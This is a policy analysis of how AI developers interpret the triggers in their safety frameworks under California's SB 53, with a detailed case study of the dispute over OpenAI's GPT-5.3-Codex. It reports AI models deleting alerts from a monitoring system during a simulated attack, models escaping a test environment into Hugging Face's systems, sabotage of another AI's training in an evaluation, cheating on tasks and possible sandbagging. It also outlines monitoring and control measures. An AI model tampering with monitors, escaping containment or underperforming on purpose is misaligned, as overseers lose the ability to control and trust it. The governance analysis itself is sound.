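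When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to comply with their "frontier AI framework," and OpenAI has now given that title to the new document. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not broken the law. The law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might still apply, but a violation of that ban would be harder to prove than a failure to follow the framework.

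Anthropic also keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its voluntary policy. This is reasonable because a company can experiment with ambitious commitments if a mistake won't lead to a lawsuit. However, the most detailed promises may then be unenforceable.

The new framework also covers when OpenAI will update a Model Report. For models subject to the EU Act, it promises an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example by further training or a serious incident. Every six months it will also decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

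- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

These exceptions follow the Code closely. The second is reasonable when the new model replaces the old one, because a report on the replacement will be more useful. But companies often keep selling older models to developers for months. If an update is due on April 1 and OpenAI plans to release a stronger model on April 25, it can skip the update, and customers who stay with the older model will be relying on a report that is more than six months old. The framework also doesn't specify what happens if the new model is late.

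The three exceptions seem to apply only to the six-monthly check. If they also applied to updates after a serious incident, OpenAI could leave a report uncorrected just because a new model was coming. The Code's structure rules out that broader reading, although the framework's wording leaves some room for it.

The framework does not appear to contain a test for when a model is "substantially modified," although SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they decide this. OpenAI could point to its rules on updating reports, but the main one applies only to models subject to the EU Act. OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests to check whether a report needs updating, at "appropriate trigger points" that may include the release of an updated model. Critics disputing an update in California would therefore have very little to compare the company's decision with.

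### The case for and against compute thresholds

A company knows early whether a compute threshold applies, because staff plan large training runs months in advance and can estimate their size before they begin. Test results come much later, when the company has already spent the money and may have announced a launch date. SB 53 makes use of early estimates by covering developers that have started to train a frontier model and intend to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

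Two engineers with the same training records should get nearly the same total for the number of operations used in training, whereas they could easily disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one. The total also doesn't depend on how well the company tests, so it stays the same if a model hides its abilities or testers don't push it hard enough.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues from a free-market perspective that the compute and revenue tests give SB 53 a clear and narrow scope for now, although it says the definition of a frontier model could be better. With these tests, a small company can be confident that the law doesn't apply to it, without hiring lawyers to interpret a word like "advanced."

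However, outsiders usually can't do the calculation, because companies rarely publish their training compute. Until Kaplan's article, people who followed Anthropic closely had overestimated how much compute its models used. A rule that the company can apply precisely may therefore be almost useless to a journalist or competitor who suspects a breach. Regulators are better placed if they can demand the records, as the Commission now can.

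The bigger problem is that a fixed compute threshold doesn't account for improvements in algorithms, which reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model. The companies' old rules on effective compute were meant to account for them. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. At that rate, a company could build an equally capable model by the spring of 2027 without crossing Europe's lower threshold. The actual rate is uncertain, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that the problem already exists in California.

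Lowering the threshold would bring these models back into coverage, along with models from many smaller companies. In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would start at 10^25 operations. He argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he added on November 30 that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models and would favor large laboratories that could afford the costs.

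Four days later, Kaplan's article weakened part of that argument. If some frontier Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times the 10^25 threshold. Sacks may still be right about the largest models and about the burden on startups. A revenue test like California's would address that burden better than a higher compute threshold, because it exempts small companies from most of the duties without exempting powerful models made by large companies.

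Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed in November as a basis for limits on AI development. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, but it misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and coding. Companies also rarely share their loss figures, so outsiders would find them as hard to check as compute.

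California can update its definition, but the procedure is slow. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Late amendments removed that power and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

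The California Department of Technology has to consider how simple a definition is, how early a company can tell whether it applies, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the deadline for public comments as June 1, 2026, which was six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

The state may also do more than change which models the law covers. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A company would then no longer be the only judge of whether its model met the rules. Until the Legislature acts on these recommendations, a company that trains a leading model efficiently enough can release it in California without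 owing a safety report.

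## GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over when a safeguard was required

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, soon after SB 53 began requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The dispute was over whether the words "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework limited one safeguard to models that can work for long periods without human direction. Nobody disputed that the framework covered the model, which had a detailed system card from the first day.

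### The release and the allegation

GPT-5.3-Codex powers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can carry out long software tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated February 5, describes the release as the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of important security flaws.

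OpenAI applied the High rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model was this capable. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on competition-style puzzles, and only slightly better at exploiting known types of flaws in web applications (90 percent against 87). But it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

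The framework considers two main ways a model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to do so, or the model could cause the harm itself because it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI had prepared for malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and restricting suspicious accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also delayed full API access and started a program for vetted security professionals.

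The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to put in place the required safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" and said the group had misread the framework. OpenAI's position was that a model needs these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

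The disputed safeguard applies to OpenAI's own use of the model, so customers would not have noticed whether it was in place. A coding agent used inside the company may have access to its code and computers. If the agent is also good at hacking, it might escape its restrictions or disable the software that monitors it.

If the framework did require the safeguard, OpenAI apparently released the model without it, and the company didn't claim otherwise. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the system reviewed the models' actions only afterward. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks."

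### Where the condition appears

OpenAI sets out its capability thresholds in a table. For each threshold, one column describes the ability, the next describes the risk, and the last lists the safeguards.

The risk column in the High cybersecurity row describes two dangers. Attackers could launch far more cyberattacks, and a model could get around the technical restrictions on it, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. The description of the second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability."

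The safeguards column for the same row lists four measures:

- security controls that meet the High standard
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment
- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment
- work on better policies and tools for cyberdefense

None of these items mentions autonomy.

A second table covers what OpenAI calls Research Categories, abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track as closely. One of them is long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a cyberattack. In the "Potential response" column, OpenAI writes that it will "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category.

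The table below shows how each side's reading deals with these passages and with the framework's appendix on misaligned models.

| Passage | If every High cyber model needs the safeguard | If only autonomous ones do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk column | Explains why the ability is dangerous, but doesn't limit the safeguard | Describes the only danger that the safeguard addresses, and so limits it |
| Safeguards column | Applies as written, whenever internal deployment is large-scale | Has a further condition that the column leaves out |
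| Entry on long-range autonomy | Requires a report for any model that is High in any category | Requires a report only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Appendix on misaligned models | Lets a company satisfy the requirement by showing that the model lacks autonomy | Lists a way to satisfy a requirement that wouldn't apply to such a model |

### Which reading fits the framework better

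OpenAI's reading makes good sense of the safeguard's purpose. The framework doesn't list misalignment safeguards for models that are High in biology or in AI self-improvement, so the reason for them must be specific to cybersecurity. The obvious reason is the second danger in the risk column, that a model could break out of its restrictions. If only models with long-range autonomy pose that danger, a model without that autonomy doesn't need the safeguard.

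The other entries in the research table also support OpenAI's reading. For example, the response to a model that can copy itself and resist shutdown is to start tracking that ability closely, which OpenAI clearly meant to do only if the ability became a real concern. The natural way to read the entry on long-range autonomy would be the same, as a response to a model that has it. The opposite reading would require a misalignment report for every model that is High in biology, including ChatGPT agent and all its successors.

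OpenAI could also have cited the framework's procedure for choosing safeguards. The company first identifies the plausible ways a risk could arise in a particular deployment, then chooses measures to address them. If a model can't plausibly cause a certain kind of harm, the procedure doesn't call for safeguards against it. However, the Safeguards Report is supposed to explain that analysis and assess the remaining risk, so this argument wouldn't excuse OpenAI from writing one.

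The wording of the safeguards column favors the Midas Project's reading. Its second and third items each include a condition, "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment." The drafters evidently added conditions in that column when they wanted to limit a safeguard, and they didn't mention autonomy there.

The appendix is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims a company could make to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability," which OpenAI would support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. Others include that the model consistently follows instructions and that people and other AI systems reliably oversee it. The appendix therefore treats showing a lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement, whereas under OpenAI's reading the requirement would not apply to a cyber model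 without autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reported that Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The critics seem to have the better argument about the safeguards column and the appendix. But the entry on long-range autonomy is ambiguous, and OpenAI's account of its intent is believable.

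The two readings are more similar in practice than they appear, because both allow a company to rely on a model's lack of autonomy. But the Midas Project's reading would have required OpenAI to support that claim with test results in a report, while OpenAI's own reading allowed it to decide that the model lacked autonomy and skip the report.

### How OpenAI judged the model's autonomy

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and no threshold for it. It relied on proxy tests, which measure a related ability. The only one it named was TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes through a computer's command line. Without a threshold, OpenAI hadn't specified what score would count as evidence of autonomy.

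A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it. However, a board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Some results in the card suggest that the model had a fair amount of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency." One attack required keeping control of a machine over an unreliable connection, and this was the first model OpenAI had seen do so reliably. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before its release, observed that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis.

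In another simulated attack, the model set off so many alerts that the exercise blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that recorded the alerts, and deleted them. OpenAI hadn't meant this to be possible. After it fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success. The episode isn't evidence of misalignment, because the model was carrying out an attack as instructed, but tampering with a monitoring system is very close to the second danger in OpenAI's risk column.

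Other results support OpenAI's conclusion. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on multistage attacks that required planning and recovering from setbacks, and it solved none of them. On Irregular's other challenges, when the model stopped before finding a solution, it had often given up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to. OpenAI's simulated networks were also easier to attack than real ones, because they had less clutter and few of the defenses that a well-protected company would use.

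The evidence makes it plausible that GPT-5.3-Codex could not have carried out on its own a long operation against a well-defended company, but it is not strong enough to establish this.

Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, told the model to sabotage the training of another AI. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human experts. Apollo warned that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability." OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied largely on the model's inability. The tasks were short, though, and the model was following instructions. Apollo found that it rarely deceived people of its own accord.

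### When nobody can measure the condition

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This objection applies even if OpenAI was right about what "in conjunction with" meant. A rule that depends on a condition also needs a default for when nobody knows whether the condition is met.

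| What the company knows | Every High cyber model needs safeguards | Only autonomous ones do; in doubt, assume autonomy | Only autonomous ones do; in doubt, assume none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has long-range autonomy | Required | Required | Required |
| The tests are inconclusive | Required | Required | Not required |
| The model lacks it | Required, but the test results may be enough | Not required | Not required |

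If the tests were inconclusive, as the card suggests, OpenAI's position holds only in the case shown in the last column. That case requires both that the condition existed and that OpenAI could treat it as unmet without conclusive evidence.

That second assumption is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI handled the cybersecurity rating. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, whereas for autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. Under the framework, OpenAI may also have to assume that a model has the highest level of ability it could plausibly have if it might be deliberately underperforming on tests.

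The two abilities also overlap. Automating a whole cyberattack is one of the two routes to the High level, and it is also OpenAI's example of what a model with long-range autonomy could do. A model that reached High that way would have long-range autonomy almost by definition, except perhaps when an attack required tricking people as well as breaking into computers. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole attacks, so it should also have had trouble ruling out long-range autonomy.

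In OpenAI's defense, nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better test might reveal it. If any doubt counted against the company, the condition would have no effect until someone invented a much better test. But OpenAI could have set a provisional cutoff on its proxy tests, as it had for hacking. A score above the cutoff would have meant that OpenAI should treat the model as autonomous, even without proof that it was.

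Autonomy remained difficult to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the length of tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure. A rule with a 100-hour cutoff would cover or exclude the same model depending on how testers scored its cheating.

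### A clarification on the day of release

OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in a note near the end of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The company said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cyber model required the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework.

The timing could be innocent. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, so the company may have discovered that the rule was unclear only when it first had to apply that row of the table to a release. OpenAI also volunteered the note and the admission about its monitoring, which made it much easier for critics to bring their complaint.

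But OpenAI had time to correct the text before the release. The framework had been public for almost ten months, and OpenAI described its cyber safeguards as the product of "months-long" work. Without a correction, someone who read only the framework couldn't have known about the extra condition. Gallagher also pointed out that OpenAI claimed in the card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High rating, but didn't address the missing one until much later in the document.

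Calling the change a clarification implied that the rule had always been narrower and that OpenAI had never broken it. Amending the framework would have meant accepting that the old text required the safeguard, at least until the amendment. Calvin objected, writing that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release."

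SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to amend its safety plan. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies write their own plans and change them as needed. Anthropic had amended its security standard for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. That change was also open to criticism, but it avoided a dispute over what the old standard meant.

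### The Attorney General and the framework since February

In February, the office of California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune covered the dispute again in July and reported no action against OpenAI.

If a case were brought, a court would have to decide whether the law covered GPT-5.3-Codex and how to read an ambiguous promise that OpenAI wrote itself. The public argument mostly skipped these questions, and OpenAI's statement to Fortune didn't address whether the model was above the law's compute threshold. A similar complaint about a later model would be harder to bring because the Frontier Governance Framework has since become OpenAI's official framework under the law.

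OpenAI has been slow to revise the Preparedness Framework. In August, it was still promising to "evolve" the document. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on September 1 it announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, apparently without having updated the framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

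### How OpenAI handled later models

OpenAI used the same reasoning for its next two High cyber models. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, OpenAI reported no evidence of long-range autonomy. It again cited TerminalBench, and it said that similar models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, had trouble staying coherent and pursuing a goal during internal use. Observations from internal use are better evidence than a proxy test alone because they come from real work, but these partly concern an earlier model.

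OpenAI reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.5 in April. It also found that the model was slightly more misaligned than earlier ones in most categories, although it saw no severe cases.

By May, OpenAI had an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. This was the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI noticed unwanted behavior that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access with monitoring. If the model was also High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have needed misalignment safeguards before using it on a large scale, even under the company's narrower reading.

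The argument from lack of autonomy became much weaker in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* that the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston recalled OpenAI's February defense and asked, "where are the safeguards now".

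The break-in shows that the danger in the risk column was real and that OpenAI's models posed it within about five months of the dispute. It doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an older and weaker model. Some critics argued that the models involved in the break-in were already Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified stronger safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) maintained that GPT-5.6 Sol was only High.

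After the break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a stricter system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

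The new monitoring applies to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gave the company a financial reason to avoid a broad requirement. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

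OpenAI no longer has to establish that a model has long-range autonomy before this monitoring applies. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its *Safety overview* described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment." OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's measures for internal deployment.

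## What the cases have in common, and which triggers leave least room for interpretation

In each of the main disputes of 2025 and 2026, the company that wanted to release a model also decided what its promises required for that model. OpenAI, Google and xAI relied on five different grounds, and in one case xAI gave none. Whether outsiders could check a decision depended heavily on the kind of trigger in the promise.

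### The grounds that companies gave

| Release | Ground | When the reason became public | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Stronger models existed | Within a day of release | Partly. Benchmark scores were public, but results on dangerous abilities were not |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The release was "experimental" | Nine days after release | Mostly. Anyone could see that the public had access, but not whether Google had finished its tests |
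| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | It ran on an existing model | After release, in reply to a watchdog group | Not until Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Its intended use was coding | In the model card, two days before the announcement | Yes. The limit and the score were both public |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The model lacked long-range autonomy | In the system card, on the day of release | No. OpenAI had no robust test of autonomy |
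| Grok 4 | None | Never | No |

The company made the decision in all six cases. OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the decision on GPT-5.3-Codex, but the public doesn't know who within the companies made the other decisions.

xAI's reason for Grok Code Fast 1 was one of the weakest and also the easiest to check, because its promise was a number. OpenAI may have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but nobody could confirm it. A count of known breaches therefore makes a precise policy look worse than a vague one, since critics can prove a breach only when the wording lets them.

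Gallagher sorts several of the same cases differently, by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. Her categories help show what a law would have to prevent. But saying that a company "evaded" a rule makes a claim about its motive, while the reason it gave is usually on record.

A newer dispute doesn't fit any of the grounds in the table. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it one of three tiers for each kind. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the tiers did not appear in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with these releases.

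OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Neither point explains the missing tiers, and the older framework has no category for loss of control. Under the European rules the full report goes to a regulator, so OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but it could easily have told the public if it had.

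### How common missing and thin reports are

Some of the gaps are in the companies' policies themselves. When METR compared twelve policies in December 2025, all but Cohere's, Nvidia's and xAI's specified when or how often the company would test its models. All twelve included some plan for accountability. But only xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, and xAI has since dropped its limit.

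The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Only five companies had published a safety framework. Two of the other four, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), had promised one at Seoul. The reviewers found that companies rarely set quantitative thresholds, so the public can't tell what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards.

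These grades average the opinions of a small panel of reviewers, who could weight the evidence as they liked. The reviewers relied mostly on what companies chose to disclose, which the institute acknowledges makes it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about good ones.

Another index, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), covers thirteen companies. Seven submitted a report on their flagship model, and the Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Whether a company submitted its own report is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Meta submitted one on Llama 4, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers later gave the company a D+ for sharing information, compared with a B+ for Anthropic.

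Meta's model card for Llama 4 is an example of a thin report. Meta released the model in April 2025 with weights that anyone could download. The card has a few paragraphs on Meta's tests of whether the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the model came to a dangerous level.

Meta's report on a 2026 model, Muse Spark, was much fuller. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared it with seven documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta disclosed that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology were probably high-risk before safeguards, then argued that several layers of protection had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Samadi judges a report by whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from test result to threshold, safeguard, remaining risk and decision. A report's length doesn't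 determine whether it meets this standard.

Two studies of larger groups of models found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90 percent included the technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, audited 14 widely used image and video generators and found no public model card for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. The paper notes that their makers may still have good safeguards. The Seoul pledge wouldn't require a report on these products, because it covers only general-purpose AI.

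California's legislature reached much the same conclusion about voluntary reporting. It found in SB 53 that not all developers provided "consistent and sufficient" reporting, according to the text reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases.

Releases with no safety documents at all may have become less common since then. Campsie, Hall and wisdom wrote in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (September 2026) that most new models came with some combination of benchmark results, safety tests and system cards. They complained that companies test different things, and that even companies reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions or settings.

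None of these surveys counts releases, so they can't show what share of models came out without a promised report. The two company indexes concentrate on flagship models, so they are likely to miss lesser ones such as GPT-4.1 and Grok Code Fast 1.

### What the evidence can show about motive

Each decision in the table of grounds saved the company time, work or an awkward disclosure, which is what one would expect if companies read their promises in their own favor. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

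However, the six cases are a biased sample. They became disputes because a company had read its promise narrowly, and critics have little reason to write about broad readings. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for weapons. OpenAI canceled a release over safety concerns in September 2026, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026). Companies do sometimes accept a real disadvantage, then, though these decisions don't show whether they acted out of caution, fear of lawsuits or concern for their reputation.

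The public record can establish what a company promised, what it published and when, but not whether someone at Google knew which model Deep Think was running on when the company gave its first answer. Internal messages could establish that, and a court might obtain them in a case under SB 53. But the argument for better triggers doesn't depend on bad faith, because honest staff facing a launch date and ambiguous wording will probably choose the reading that lets them launch.

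### Five tests for a trigger

A trigger leaves little room for a convenient reading if it passes these tests:

1. Outsiders can observe whether a release meets it.
2. The company settles what it means before the release.
3. Doubt counts toward coverage, so the duty applies unless the company can show that it doesn't.
4. It follows risk, which means that it covers dangerous models and leaves out harmless ones.
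5. It is hard to avoid by design, for instance by renaming a product or dividing a launch into stages.

The table rates the main kinds of trigger. The ratings are rough, and some would change with careful drafting.

| Trigger | Observable | Settled before release | Doubt counts toward coverage | Follows risk | Hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry frontier | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
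| Company's own best model | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Fixed amount of training compute | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Rise in effective compute | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Calendar interval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benchmark score | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Public availability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Internal judgment | No | No | Sometimes | Partly | No |

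No trigger meets every criterion. Outsiders can easily observe only two, a date and public access, and neither depends on how dangerous a model is. The others track danger to some degree, but each depends on a measurement the company makes or a comparison it chooses.

Comparisons with the industry frontier would be difficult even if everyone agreed on one score. On a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 when it came out, compared with 142.7 for OpenAI's o1, the previous leader. The 90 percent confidence intervals overlap (142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini, 140.9 to 143.7 for o1). The frontier was rising by about 14 points a year, so Google's lead equaled about seven weeks of progress. Google advertised that lead, but a company wanting to avoid a report could have argued that the two models were tied.

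Triggers based on effective compute can miss gains in capability, a problem that became clear only in December 2026, when Anthropic published its pretraining loss figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic's old retest rule used pretraining performance to estimate effective compute, so by that measure the three models were almost equal. The fourfold threshold would not have required new tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only the calendar rule could have.

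OpenAI's models show the same pattern. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are inexact. Kaplan warned that a limit based only on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, which is the kind of avoidance the fifth test is about.

Anthropic no longer backs the training-compute threshold it once supported. It called California's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it endorsed SB 53, but has proposed 10^25 since June 2026, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish's remarks in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He blamed reliance on the higher threshold for the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face break-in, although the statute's narrow definition of an incident may also have mattered. He expected the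 lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently. The proposal deserves to be taken seriously because it would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models.

Benchmark scores depend on how much computation the tester allows. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, longer tasks require more computation, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest ones first and makes the model look weaker than it is. A company could therefore stay below a score limit just by testing with a small computation budget. A good score-based trigger has to specify the budget, the tools and the version of the test as well as the score.

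A trigger based on public availability does not cover models that a company uses only internally. In August 2026, Anthropic's regular Risk Report discussed an unreleased system, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). A promise that applied only to public releases would not have required that disclosure. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." For models that automate research or could break out of a test environment, the period before release may be the riskiest.

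### Which releases each trigger would have covered

The next table applies the triggers to the six disputed releases. "Danger test score" means a result beyond a limit or warning level that the company had set.

| Release | Industry frontier on release day | Company's own best model | Training compute, raw or effective | Danger test score | Public availability | Company's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
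| GPT-4.1 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Not covered |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Report due later |
| Deep Think upgrade | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| Grok 4 | Probably | Yes | Unknown | No limit in force | Yes | Not stated |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | No | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Report due, limit not applied |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Unclear | Probably | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Report due, one safeguard not applied |

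The compute column is "unknown" throughout because the companies haven't published the figures. A calendar rule would have covered all six models eventually, but not necessarily on the day people began using them.

Public availability is the only trigger that clearly covers every release. If the companies had promised a safety report by the first day of public access, they would have owed one at launch for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Deep Think upgrade and Grok 4. That promise would not have affected Grok Code Fast 1 or GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reports on time. The disputes over those two models concerned a limit and a safeguard, and such duties should depend on how dangerous the model is. The record therefore supports basing the trigger for reports on public access and the trigger for safeguards on test results.

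The table makes public availability look like a better trigger than it is, because it includes only public releases. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was unreleased, and a rule based on public access would not have applied to it.

### Proposals for better triggers

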